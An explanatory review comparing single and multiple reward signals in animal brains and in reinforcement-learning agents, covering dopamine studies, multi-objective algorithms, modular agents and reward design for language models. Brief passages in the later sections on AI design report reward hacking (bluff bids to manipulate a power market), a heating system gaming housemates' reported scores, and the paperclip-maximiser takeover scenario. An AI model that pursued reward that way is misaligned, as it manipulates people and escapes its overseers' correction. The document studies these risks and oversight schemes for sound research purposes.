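Other mechanisms could also do this. An animal could *plan*, by learning what follows what and working out the consequences using its present needs. It could also learn how often each situation leads to each other situation, a method known as the *successor representation*, and evaluate the result afresh. Both methods can adapt to any change in reward, while reward bases can adapt only to a change in the weights of needs that the animal already tracks. But reward bases need less memory. On a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, Millidge and colleagues' agent stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, against 36 × 36 = 1,296 for the successor representation, and performed about as well. They accept that mammals may also plan, but claim that animals needn't do so to respond to a change of need.

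The model has weaknesses. To reproduce the salt experiment, Millidge and colleagues assumed an inborn system for tracking salt and picked a constant that scaled the model's values to the rats' approaches. The model also weights future rewards by present needs, so a squirrel that had just eaten its fill would see no value in burying nuts for the winter. Like the earlier theories that give each need its own weight, it leaves out the interactions between needs that Keramati and Gutkin's model captures.

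The rats' behaviour fits a scalar reward whose value for salt depends on the body's salt level. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses such a reward and reproduces the way the taste of salt and the need for it work together. The experiment does rule out a single stored value per cue that changes only through experience. Adding the body's state to the squares of the grid doesn't solve the problem, because a learner that stores a separate value for each combination of cue and salt level has no learned value for a salt level it has never experienced. It would also need to store many more values. With ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, 36 squares become 3,600 states, while two reward bases need 72 numbers.

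To behave as the rats did, an animal must therefore know something about how its reward depends on need and be able to apply that knowledge to a new case. Separate values are one way to store it. The salt experiment is consistent with describing reward as a scalar, but not with the simplest way of learning from a scalar reward.

### Do dopamine neurons all carry the same signal?

On the standard theory, dopamine neurons in the midbrain broadcast one reward prediction error. Reward bases would require a separate error for each need, so different neurons should respond to different rewards. Millidge and colleagues tested this on the recordings from Lak's monkey, which they believed were the only published ones that compared different types of reward in single dopamine neurons. The data cover 19 neurons from that one animal.

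All 19 neurons responded more strongly to pictures that predicted more valuable rewards, as a common currency would require. But in 7 of them, the response also depended on the type of reward. Some of these were more sensitive to value when the reward was juice, others when it was banana. Millidge and colleagues shuffled the juice and banana labels a thousand times and never found as many as 7 such neurons. Two neurons reduced their firing after the picture for the large piece of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most neurons appeared to mix the errors for food and liquid in different proportions. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network can still learn the separate values from such mixtures. They describe the result as preliminary, which seems right because the data come from one monkey.

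Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a sharper division in mice. They recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons while thirsty mice drank for five minutes. About 22% of the neurons became active as the mice licked. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the water bottle was gone, a second wave of activity began in 39% of the neurons. This wave followed the dilution of the blood. It also appeared when the experimenters put water straight into the stomach, but salty water did not cause it.

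Liquid food in the stomach activated other neurons, 10% during the infusion and 13% afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food. Food in the gut led to dopamine release in only one of the seven sites that Grove and colleagues measured, the amygdala, while water that had reached the blood led to a long release in the midbrain.

They then tested whether the late signal matters for learning. Mice drank two flavoured solutions. Each lick of one sent plain water into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent salt water. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with plain water, but they learned no preference if the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons only after the bottle had gone. This shows that the delayed signal is necessary for learning about drinks. It doesn't show that the brain keeps a separate value for water, because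 the procedure silenced the neurons for food and water alike.

Three years later, Mamaligas and colleagues, from some of the same laboratories, reported a different pattern for sounds. In thirsty mice, 62% of the dopamine neurons responded to both the food tone and the water tone, as did 72% in hungry mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone tended to respond strongly to the other. Need changed the size of the responses. In hungry mice, the average response to the food tone was nearly three times the response to the water tone (1.48 against 0.51, in standard deviations), and in thirsty mice the response to the water tone was larger by a similar margin.

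Artificial hunger had the same selective effect. When the experimenters switched on hunger-inducing neurons in mice that had eaten as much as they liked, the response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. This study is a preprint. The correlation between the two responses accounted for only 25 to 30% of the variation among neurons, so the neurons may be somewhat specialised.

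The two studies are compatible if dopamine neurons treat signals from outside the body differently from signals inside it, as Mamaligas and colleagues suggest. Tones that predict food or water would then affect largely the same neurons, with responses scaled by current need, while the later effects of food and water on the body would affect different neurons. For example, a squirrel's brain would value the sight of a stream on a shared scale, but learn what the water did for its body through a separate pathway.

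Flies seem to have more clearly separated signals for different drives. Millidge and colleagues cite evidence that different dopamine neurons in fruit flies respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli. *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* (2025) likewise attributes hunger- and thirst-dependent behaviour to specific subsets of these neurons. A fly's brain is very different from a squirrel's, but flies show that evolution can produce learning systems with separate signals.

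It is also unclear whether dopamine drives every want. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), midbrain dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt differently depending on the animal's salt balance. But a drug that blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of those neurons, did not affect the animals' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. Some needs may therefore rely on this pathway more than others.

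### What follows for one reward or many

Since an animal may learn from one reward or several, and may or may not compare its options on one scale, there are four possible combinations:

| | Learns from one reward | Learns from several rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Compares options on one scale** | Ordinary temporal-difference learning | Reward bases |
| **Has no such scale** | Habits strengthened directly by one reward | Separate drives under a fixed ranking |

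The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with the top left cell unless the animal also plans. The experiments on trade-offs are evidence against the bottom right cell as a complete account, since rats, monkeys and people respond to the amounts on both sides of a trade-off. The choice between the other two cells depends on how seriously one takes Hayden and Niv's doubts about value signals. The dopamine recordings support several learning signals, at least for what happens inside the body after a meal, but they come from few animals.

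Vamplew and colleagues place their argument from the brain in the right-hand column. Part of it is that dopamine's prediction error drives learning in many domains, but that doesn't imply several rewards. A prediction error is an error about some quantity, so if all dopamine neurons carried the same error, there would be only one quantity, however many domains it covered. The relevant evidence is whether the neurons differ in what they respond to. The work of Grove and of Millidge, which appeared after Vamplew and colleagues first posted their reply, supports them better than the argument they gave.

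They also cite Steven Byrnes's description of the brain, which distinguishes three kinds of dopamine signal: a prediction error for basic goals, a prediction error for carrying out movements, and an error for supervised learning, in which the brain learns to match a correct answer. A squirrel could use all three while reaching for a nut, with hunger as its only drive. The description is good evidence that the brain has several learning systems, but it doesn't show that hunger and thirst use different ones.

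Their remaining argument is that the value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varies with hunger and thirst, so it can't belong to a system with a single objective. But a single scalar reward that depends on need would also make the signal vary this way. The variation rules out only a fixed value for each food. In the reward-bases model, the signal would be the weighted total of several rewards at the moment of choice, so we can't distinguish that model from a single need-dependent reward by recording the total alone.

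To separate them, an experimenter would have to track the same dopamine neurons in one animal while it learned about a new food when hungry and a new drink when thirsty, then reverse its needs before it tasted either again. Mamaligas and colleagues used tones, tested both needs and recorded dopamine neurons, but they could not reliably identify the same neurons from one day to the next.

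## How does an agent learn from several rewards at once, and does it help?

The reward-bases model, in which an animal stores a separate value for each need, is a form of *multi-objective reinforcement learning*. In these methods, the agent receives a vector of rewards and keeps the trade-off between them separate from the rewards themselves. Vamplew and colleagues claim that such an agent adapts almost at once when its priorities change, but whether it does depends on what it stores.

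### One update with two drives

Many of these methods extend Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989 that stores one number, the estimated return, for each action in each state. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two changes that several rewards require. The stored number becomes a list with one entry per reward, and a utility function decides which list is best. One step of learning then goes as follows:

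1. In state s, the agent takes action a, receives a vector reward and arrives in a new state s′.
2. It applies the utility function to the list it has stored for each action in s′ and finds the best one, a*.
3. It moves each entry i of the list for a in s part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for a*:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α × [rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

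Suppose the squirrel is halfway up its hill, and its stored list for climbing is (2, 0) in the order food, water. It climbs, eats a berry on the way and loses a unit of water, so its reward is (1, −1). At the top it can eat nuts, with a stored list of (6, 0), or drink from a puddle, with a stored list of (0, 5). With weights of 1 and 1, the nuts score 6 and the puddle 5, so a* is eating nuts. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the update is:

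| Entry | Old estimate | Reward | Discounted estimate for eating nuts | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Water | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The new list adds up to 3.7. A scalar learner with the same weights would have started from an estimate of 2, received a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, and moved halfway towards 5.4, which also gives 3.7. As long as the weights stay fixed, the two learners make the same choices at every step, so the longer list uses extra memory without changing those choices.

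If the squirrel had been thirsty, with weights of 1 for food and 3 for water, the puddle would have scored 15 against 6 for the nuts. Both entries would then have moved towards the puddle's values, and the new list for climbing would have been (1.5, 1.75). So the list records what the squirrel will get if it keeps acting on its current weights, not everything the hilltop has to offer.

With a non-linear utility, the agent also needs a record of how much of each reward it has received so far, and it scores each action by the totals it would end up with. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues add that it must track the time too, which they believe earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning missed.

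For example, suppose the squirrel judges its life by the smaller of its two totals, which so far are 3 for food and 2 for water. One plan would add (0, 10) to its food and water totals, and another would add (5, 5). If those additions count in full, the plans end at (3, 12) and (8, 7), and the second is better because its smaller total is 7 rather than 3. If so much time has passed that discounting has shrunk future rewards to a tenth, the plans end at (3, 3) and (3.5, 2.5), and the first is better. The better plan therefore depends on how much time has passed, even when the squirrel's location and totals so far are the same.

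### One policy or a set of policies

With fixed weights, this algorithm learns one policy, which is called *single-policy* learning. A *multi-policy* learner learns a set of policies that includes a best one for every trade-off the agent might later need. For weighted sums, this set is called a *convex coverage set*. Suppose the squirrel can choose nuts worth (6, 0) in food and water, a puddle worth (0, 5) or a stream at the bottom of the hill worth (0, 4). The set needs only two policies, one for the nuts and one for the puddle, because no weights make the stream better than the puddle. The nuts are best when food has more than 5/11 of the total weight, and the puddle is best when it has less.

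In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe a commuter who usually balances time, cost and comfort in the same way. On the day of an important meeting, the commuter can pick a different policy from a prepared set, whereas a conventional method would have to work out a new one from scratch. They also point out that switching can be expensive. A government that changes its plans for military equipment after several years must pay to wind down one production line and start another.

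These sets can be large. In a small test problem that Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues use, a submarine searches for treasure and has to balance the value of what it finds against the time it takes. Ten policies lie on the Pareto front. Only four of them are best for some weighted sum, but an agent that might need any non-linear utility has to keep all ten.

### When the priorities change

Suppose the squirrel has finished learning with equal weights and then becomes so thirsty that water counts three times as much as food. To keep the numbers simple, ignore the berry, the water lost in climbing and the discounting. Three kinds of learner would now behave differently at the midpoint of the hill:

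| Learner | Stored for climbing | Stored for descending | What it does next | Worth under the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 6 | 4 | Climbs and eats nuts | 6 |
| Vector, one policy | (6, 0) | (0, 4) | Descends and drinks at the stream | 12 |
| Vector, set of policies | (6, 0) or (0, 5) | (0, 4) | Climbs and drinks from the puddle | 15 |

The scalar learner carries on as before because its numbers don't show how much of each total was water. The single-policy vector learner does better, but it misses the puddle. It has always eaten nuts at the top, so its list for climbing contains no water, and it would have to relearn that climbing can lead to a drink. Only the learner with a set of policies makes the best choice immediately. The example supports the claim by Vamplew and colleagues, who attribute the advantage to multi-policy learning, but it also shows that a vector reward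 alone is not enough.

Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with neural networks. In Minecart, their test environment, a cart leaves its base, drives to one of five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. The agent sees only images. Its reward has three entries, the amounts of the two ores sold and the fuel used, and the weights are their prices. In the standard layout, each of seven policies is best at some prices. In one experiment the prices jumped to random values every 50,000 steps. In another they drifted continually, reaching new random values every ten attempts at the task.

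Abels and colleagues compared several agents. One trained a single network on the current reward weights and had to relearn after every change. Another stored a network for each useful policy and started from whichever best suited the new weights. A third, the *conditioned network*, received the weights as an input, so one network could represent many policies. It trained on each remembered experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights it had encountered earlier. A variant trained only with weights picked at random from those it had encountered. The last agent matched this variant, except that its network produced one total value per action instead of a separate value for each reward.

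The table shows average *regret* over the last 250,000 steps. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return an agent got, so lower numbers are better.

| Agent | Values it stores | Sudden changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearns for each change | Lists | 0.207 | 0.319 |
| Stores a network per policy | Lists | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | Lists | 0.068 | 0.064 |
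| Conditioned network, random weights only | Lists | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| Conditioned scalar network, random weights only | Totals | 0.253 | 0.267 |

Whether an agent has prepared for other trade-offs seems to matter most. The relearning agent had a vector reward and stored lists of values, but after sudden changes its regret was about three times that of the agents that had kept something for other reward weights. The single-policy squirrel missed the puddle because of the same weakness.

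Preparation also has drawbacks. Storing a separate network for each policy worked well when the reward weights stayed fixed for 50,000 steps, but when they kept drifting, no network had time to become accurate. The agent then kept old policies whose values it had overestimated and discarded better new ones. An agent that replays recent experiences also mostly replays ones that suit its current reward weights, and these are a poor guide to how to act under others. The agents in the table therefore had a second memory that kept varied experiences. Without it, the conditioned network's regret after sudden changes was 0.184 instead of 0.068.

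### Can a scalar learner do the same?

Vamplew and colleagues wrote in a 2023 summary of their case that a scalar reward "encodes a single, fixed weighting of objectives", but this is true only if the state leaves out whatever the weights depend on. A scalar learner that had thirst in its state and had often been parched on this hill would go straight to the puddle. Likewise, an engineer can give a scalar network the current prices as input.

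The last two rows of the table are an imperfect test of this reply. Both networks received the weights and practised with weights picked at random. They differed mainly in whether they produced lists or totals, and the one that produced totals had more than twice the regret after sudden changes. Abels and colleagues suggest that it could not exploit the structure in the separate rewards. However, no agent in their main comparison both produced totals and used the better practice rule, which had cut the regret of the other conditioned networks by a third or more. The result is good evidence that lists are easier to learn from, but the difference might have been smaller if the network that produced totals had been trained better.

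The scalar network also had an advantage that a true scalar learner would lack. Its memory stored the amounts of ore and fuel separately, so it could replay an old experience with new weights. An agent that receives only the total can't do this. A squirrel with this limitation would have to become parched to learn what the puddle is worth to a parched squirrel, unless it could generalise from milder thirst. The rats that went to the salt lever when they first became salt-deficient didn't need such experience, so a simple scalar learner is a poor model of them.

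The limitation probably matters less for everyday needs. An animal gets hungry and thirsty every day, so it practices in most of the states it will meet. Abels and colleagues note that preparing a full set of policies in advance also takes time that an agent could spend on its current priorities. A squirrel that learned the best route for every possible ratio of hunger to thirst would learn many routes it never used. Separate values should therefore help most with needs that are rare but very important.

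### When lists of averages mislead

Vector learners can also make errors that scalar learners don't. The estimates they store are averages, and a non-linear utility of the average can differ from the average utility of individual lives, as it did for the squirrel that flipped a coin between a life of food and a life of water.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call this problem *value function interference*. In one test, the reward has three entries, and the utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. The first action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Each is worth 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), is worth only 5. The second action always gives (8, −3, −3), worth 7, so a learner that stores averages chooses the second action. They ran 100 trials at each of many settings, and with learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action.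 Higher learning rates sometimes worked, because the estimate then jumps most of the way to the latest outcome instead of settling near the average. But the researchers think such high rates are unlikely to work in more complicated random environments.

The problem can occur even when the environment involves no chance. Suppose again that the squirrel cares about the smaller of its totals. The path east leads to a wood where it can spend the day in one of two ways, giving (10, 4) or (4, 10), each worth 4. The path west leads to a field that gives (5, 5), worth 5. Since the two days in the wood are equally good, the learner picks between them at random, as Q-learners usually do. The stored list for going east settles near the average, (7, 7), which appears to be worth 7, so the squirrel goes east and gets 4 instead of 5.

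This mistake can't happen with a weighted sum, because the average of two lists with the same score also has that score. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested a deterministic problem of this kind and found that always breaking ties in the same way, rather than at random, reduced the number of trials that ended with the wrong policy by 1,385 or 1,493, depending on which action won the ties. The larger figure is almost 30% of all the trials. Some errors remained, probably because the action a learner rates highest changes while its estimates are still settling, which mixes different outcomes into one average.

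Exact ties must be rare for animals. When Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues lowered a single entry in the reward of one of the tied options by 0.0001, almost every trial found the best policy. The problem could be more serious for learners with noisy estimates, because the noise may keep changing which action looks best. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues expect this in large neural networks, but they tested only small problems in which the agent kept a table of values.

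The same team also studied overestimation. Q-learners tend to overestimate the values of actions, because the action that looks best is often one whose estimate happens to be too high. If a learner overestimates everything by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but a utility with a threshold may not. In the submarine problem, suppose the agent wants as much treasure as possible from a trip of at most 13 steps. One policy brings back treasure worth 18.5 in 14 steps, so it ranks eighth of the ten. If the agent overestimates every entry by 2.5, the trip appears to take only 11.5 steps, and the policy ranks first.

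In 1,000 simulated choices at each level of overestimation, the threshold led to many mistakes even when the error was small, and almost every choice was wrong when it was large. A third utility function, based on the distance from an ideal outcome, did better than the threshold but worse than the weighted sum. All three did worse when the size of the error varied from estimate to estimate.

Combining the rewards into one number before learning can solve the averaging problem if what matters is the utility of each life. In the first test, an agent rewarded with the increase in utility would receive 9 for the first action whatever happened and 7 for the second, so it would learn to take the first. A scalar learner averages utilities, as this criterion requires, whereas the vector learner averages the amounts before computing their utility. So with a non-linear utility, keeping the rewards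 separate can make learning harder, even though the agent has more information.

### One learner for each need

A more radical design gives each need its own learner and lets the learners compete over what to do. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares such an agent with a single learner. The world is a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. The agent has four internal levels, one per resource, which all start at 0.5 and have an ideal value of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 at every step and rises by the amount of its resource at the agent's new position. The agent sees the resources on the nine squares around it and its own four levels. It has one life of 30,000 steps to learn the task and keep all four levels near 5.

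At each step, the single learner's reward was the reduction in its overall drive, computed with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The modular agent had four smaller networks. Each received the same input as the single learner, but its reward depended on only one level. To choose a move, the modular agent added up the four networks' values for each direction and took the direction with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

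Both agents started by moving at random and gradually relied more on what they had learned. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this random phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer phase. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners, even when the phase lasted only one step. It also reached stable levels sooner, while the single learner overshot its targets at first.

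Halfway through each agent's life, the experimenters permanently fixed the fourth level at 20, far outside the range the agents had met. The modular agent kept regulating its other three needs, but the single learner's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports simulations in various environments and finds that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew. Independent replications seem scarce.

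Dulberg and colleagues attribute the early advantage to conflict between the learners. When the food learner controls the agent's movements, it takes the agent to places the water learner would not have chosen, and the water learner learns from what the agent finds there. This is plausible, because the corners are far apart and an agent that stays in one must eventually leave as its other levels fall. However, a single learner can also explore, as Singh and colleagues' worm-hunting bird did because its scalar reward included a large bonus for novelty. Dulberg and colleagues' separate learners explored without such a bonus, which makes them easier to set up.

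The test with the fixed level is harder to interpret, because the agents differed in more than the number of rewards they received. Dulberg and colleagues defined the single learner's drive as the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of its deficits. If one level is 1 unit short and the rest are at their ideal, restoring it reduces the drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. If the fourth level is instead fixed at 20, it is 15 units from its ideal and adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum. Restoring the same unit then reduces the drive from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002.

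If Dulberg and colleagues kept this formula after they fixed the level, the single learner lost almost all incentive to look after its other needs. The modular agent's rewards were unaffected, because each depended on only one level. The needs interact this way because of the exponents, which Keramati and Gutkin chose so that a strong need would suppress unrelated ones. A single reward that summed the four separate rewards would not have collapsed this way, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of having several learners.

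Abels and colleagues got a much worse result with a similar agent, which learned the best values for each objective separately and added them up using the current weights. They explain that such values miss the necessary trade-offs. Suppose one path leads to a clearing where the squirrel can have either 10 units of food or 10 of water, but not both, and another leads to a meadow with 6 units of each. The clearing gets a food value of 10, which assumes the squirrel will eat there, and a water value of 10, which assumes it will drink. The sum, 20, is higher than the meadow's 12, so the squirrel goes to the clearing and gets only 10. The algorithm at the start of this section avoids this mistake because it updates both entries towards the same next action.

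Dulberg and colleagues' description suggests that each of their learners was also updated as if the agent would next take the action that learner rated highest. This may have done little harm because they set the discount factor to 0.5, the value that worked best for the single learner. At 0.5, a reward four steps away counts for only a sixteenth of its size, so the learners' conflicting predictions about the future had little weight. The problem would affect an animal more if it had to plan for a distant winter.

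Later work on agents with bodily needs has used both designs. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Dulberg and colleagues' model as an extension of homeostatic reinforcement learning in which independent sub-agents compete when the agent selects an action. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses an agent by Yoshida and colleagues that receives the sum of a homeostatic reward and a movement penalty and learns to regulate its body. In that work, a simple reward for capturing food did not produce regulation. The agent in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* likewise receives a single reward at each step and maximises the discounted sum. A single reward can therefore be enough for regulation if it depends on the state of the body.

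Dividing a network into modules can also help when there is no conflict between needs. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, undivided networks needed ten times as much additional training as the researchers had first given them to learn how far to trust their observations, and they still generalised less well to new conditions than modular ones. These modules did not correspond to different needs, so some of the modular agent's advantage in Dulberg and colleagues' experiments may also come from dividing the network rather than the reward.

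A single reward can express the modular agent's goal exactly. Each learner's reward was the reduction in the square of its own deficit, and the agent weighted all four learners equally, so the sum of the four rewards is a scalar reward for the same task. This reward is Markov because the state includes all four levels. Four learners with separate rewards still found good behaviour sooner than one learner did.

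## Should artificial agents be given one reward or several?

Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers should give agents several rewards. They think a single scalar reward would be a bad design even if it could produce general intelligence, and they start from an example that Silver and colleagues offered in favour of a single reward.

### Pebbles and paperclips

To show how much ability a simple reward could produce, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape stone, and eventually set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available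 resource.

The comparison shows that a powerful agent with a narrow reward is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence against scalar rewards in general. The pebble reward omits everything else people care about and has no upper limit. An engineer could correct both faults with a single number, for example by giving a reward of 1 for each of the first hundred pebbles, 0 for any more, and −1,000 for each person harmed. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and safety would be about as dangerous as the original if its utility function gave safety almost no weight.

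Their argument about how to specify a reward bears more directly on how many rewards to use. An engineer can describe a squirrel as maximising "survival" without knowing which reward signal would make a robot behave like one. Even in simple systems, agents often earn reward in ways their designers never intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of software that stores and trades a household's solar power. If it is rewarded for a comfortable home and a low bill, it may learn to manipulate the market with bluff bids.

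They also doubt that anyone could choose the right trade-off in advance, because people disagree about ethics, their priorities change, and the engineers of a self-driving car are seldom ethicists or lawyers. They expect people to find it easier to write down several rewards than one number that captures everything. This seems right about the trade-off, because someone with the authority to settle it can do so after seeing the options. Using several rewards helps less with omissions, since a designer who forgot about bluff bids would leave honesty out of a list as easily as out of a sum.

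### Reviewing and adjusting the trade-off

Vamplew and colleagues want people to be able to change an agent's trade-offs after it has started work. In their *review-and-adjust* cycle, the agent first uses multi-policy learning to prepare a policy for every utility function it might need. It then follows the policy that suits its current utility function. An overseer reviews the results after an incident or at regular intervals and decides what to change.

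Suppose a delivery robot has learned three policies. The last three columns show each policy's score, which is its number of deliveries minus a penalty for every near miss with a pedestrian.

| Policy | Deliveries a day | Near misses a day | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 3 | Score at cost 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 6 | 24 | 12 | −6 |
| Steady | 24 | 2 | 22 | 18 | 12 |
| Slow | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

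The engineers launch the robot with a penalty of 1, so it drives fast. After complaints, the overseer raises the penalty to 3, and the robot switches to the steady policy without retraining. Reviewers might instead find that the robot has been undercounting its near misses with cyclists, in which case it needs more training to correct its estimates. If residents complain about noise, which none of the robot's rewards measures, the engineers have to add an objective and change the system.

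After an accident, an agent with one objective can report only the state it perceived and that its action had the highest expected reward. An agent with several objectives can also report what it gave up and what it would have done under another trade-off. Engineers could log a single-reward robot's near misses too, which would help them understand what happened, but they wouldn't already have policies for other trade-offs.

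Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent could recognise when it is unsure which trade-off people want. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory, where the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a responsible person what to do or shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its choice for later review.

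The overseer in this cycle can be a person, the agent itself or another AI system. The last two options weaken the scheme because people would have to trust an AI overseer, and their reasons for wanting oversight would apply to it too.

In a 2022 forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley apply these ideas to an agent with one main objective, such as collecting rocks, and further objectives for safety, the law and social norms. They emphasise that human preferences can change quickly, as they have on climate change, animal rights and public health, so an agent that had to relearn after each change would lag behind. They accept that their approach usually needs more computation, and that its algorithms are less developed because it made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

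### Somebody still has to choose the rule

An agent with several rewards still needs a rule for combining them, as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept. Keeping the rewards separate lets people change the rule, but they still need another way to decide which rule is right.

The problem is clearest when the objectives belong to different people. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply vector rewards to *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to build AI that respects a range of values and people. They use three standards from Sorensen and colleagues' *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A system should consider several values, let users adjust the balance between them, and account for the preferences of a varied group. To meet the third standard, an agent could have one reward for each person and a utility function that treats everyone fairly.

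Suppose a heating system serves three housemates. Plan X gives them satisfaction scores of 9, 9 and 1, and plan Y gives each a 5. The 2024 paper discusses two fair rules. The *generalised Gini* rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest score the largest weight. *Nash social welfare* multiplies the scores and, for three people, takes the cube root.

| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Chosen plan |
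|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 19 | 15 | X |
| Generalised Gini, weights 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| Generalised Gini, weights 4, 2, 1 | 31 | 35 | Y |
| Nash social welfare | 4.3 | 5 | Y |

The three scores for each plan are the same in every row, so the choice depends only on the rule. The housemates could vote on the rule, but according to the 2024 paper, consultation takes time and voting systems have well-known flaws. The number of objectives is also limited in practice, because most of the algorithms are efficient only with two to four. A reward for each of the ten basic human values that psychologists have proposed would need ten, and a reward for each person affected could need far more.

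An agent can also game each component separately. If the heating system's rewards are the scores that the housemates report, it could increase its rewards by persuading them to report higher scores. With separate rewards, an overseer could see whose score rose, but not whether that person was any warmer.

### A single reward that adapts to the user

Four years after proposing the reward-is-enough hypothesis, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world instead of from human data. They want rewards to be *grounded*, meaning that the rewards measure the consequences of an action. A reward for a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from someone who ate the cake and said whether it was tasty, but not if it comes from an expert who only read the recipe. The signals they suggest include hunger,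 pleasure and pain, as well as profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.

They still think that one simple reward may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, but concede that pursuing a single signal does not seem, on the surface, to suit a general-purpose AI that people can steer. They propose using a neural network as the reward function, which would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a scalar. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, it might be based on their exam results. The network would be adjusted over time using the user's reported satisfaction.

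In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that the user's feedback can itself count as the single overall reward, which the agent maximises by constructing an inner reward from other signals. The optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues has the same two levels, with fitness in place of the user's feedback.

They also respond to the paperclip example, which their 2021 article did not discuss. They suggest that the reward function could change in response to signs of human concern "before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources". They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other, and accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

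Both camps now want a trade-off that people can correct after seeing its effects, but they differ over where it is kept. In the review-and-adjust cycle, an overseer can look up how many deliveries offset a near miss. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the exchange rate between sleep and steps is inside a trained network, where people may be unable to read it. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how the reward can keep adapting without drifting from what the user wants.

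Silver has since focused more on the programme than on the details of the reward. The abstract of his November talk *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025) calls the transition inevitable and cites systems that learned from experience to play Go or prove theorems. He then left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (*Era of Experience*, 2026). Sequoia Capital, an investor, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents with "no pre-training, no human data". If so, the agents would not start with knowledge of human concerns from text, so any correction by users would have to come from people in the agents' environment.

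### How language models learn from several rewards

Developers already train language models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. The simplest method is to add the rewards together, giving each a weight. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives the usual objective as the expected sum of several reward components, each already multiplied by any fixed weight. Other methods keep the components separate for longer. The 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment describes one system with separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and another that balances 19 objectives, including honesty and safety. It also describes a third system, in which developers train a copy of the model for each objective and then blend the copies in whatever proportions a user prefers.

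Several comparisons from 2026 involve GRPO, a widely used training method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Training then makes answers with high scores more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before scoring. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each reward separately and then adds the scores. The table applies both methods to four answers that can each earn 1 for being correct and 1 for having the right format.

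| Answer | Correct | Right format | Score if summed first | Score if scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

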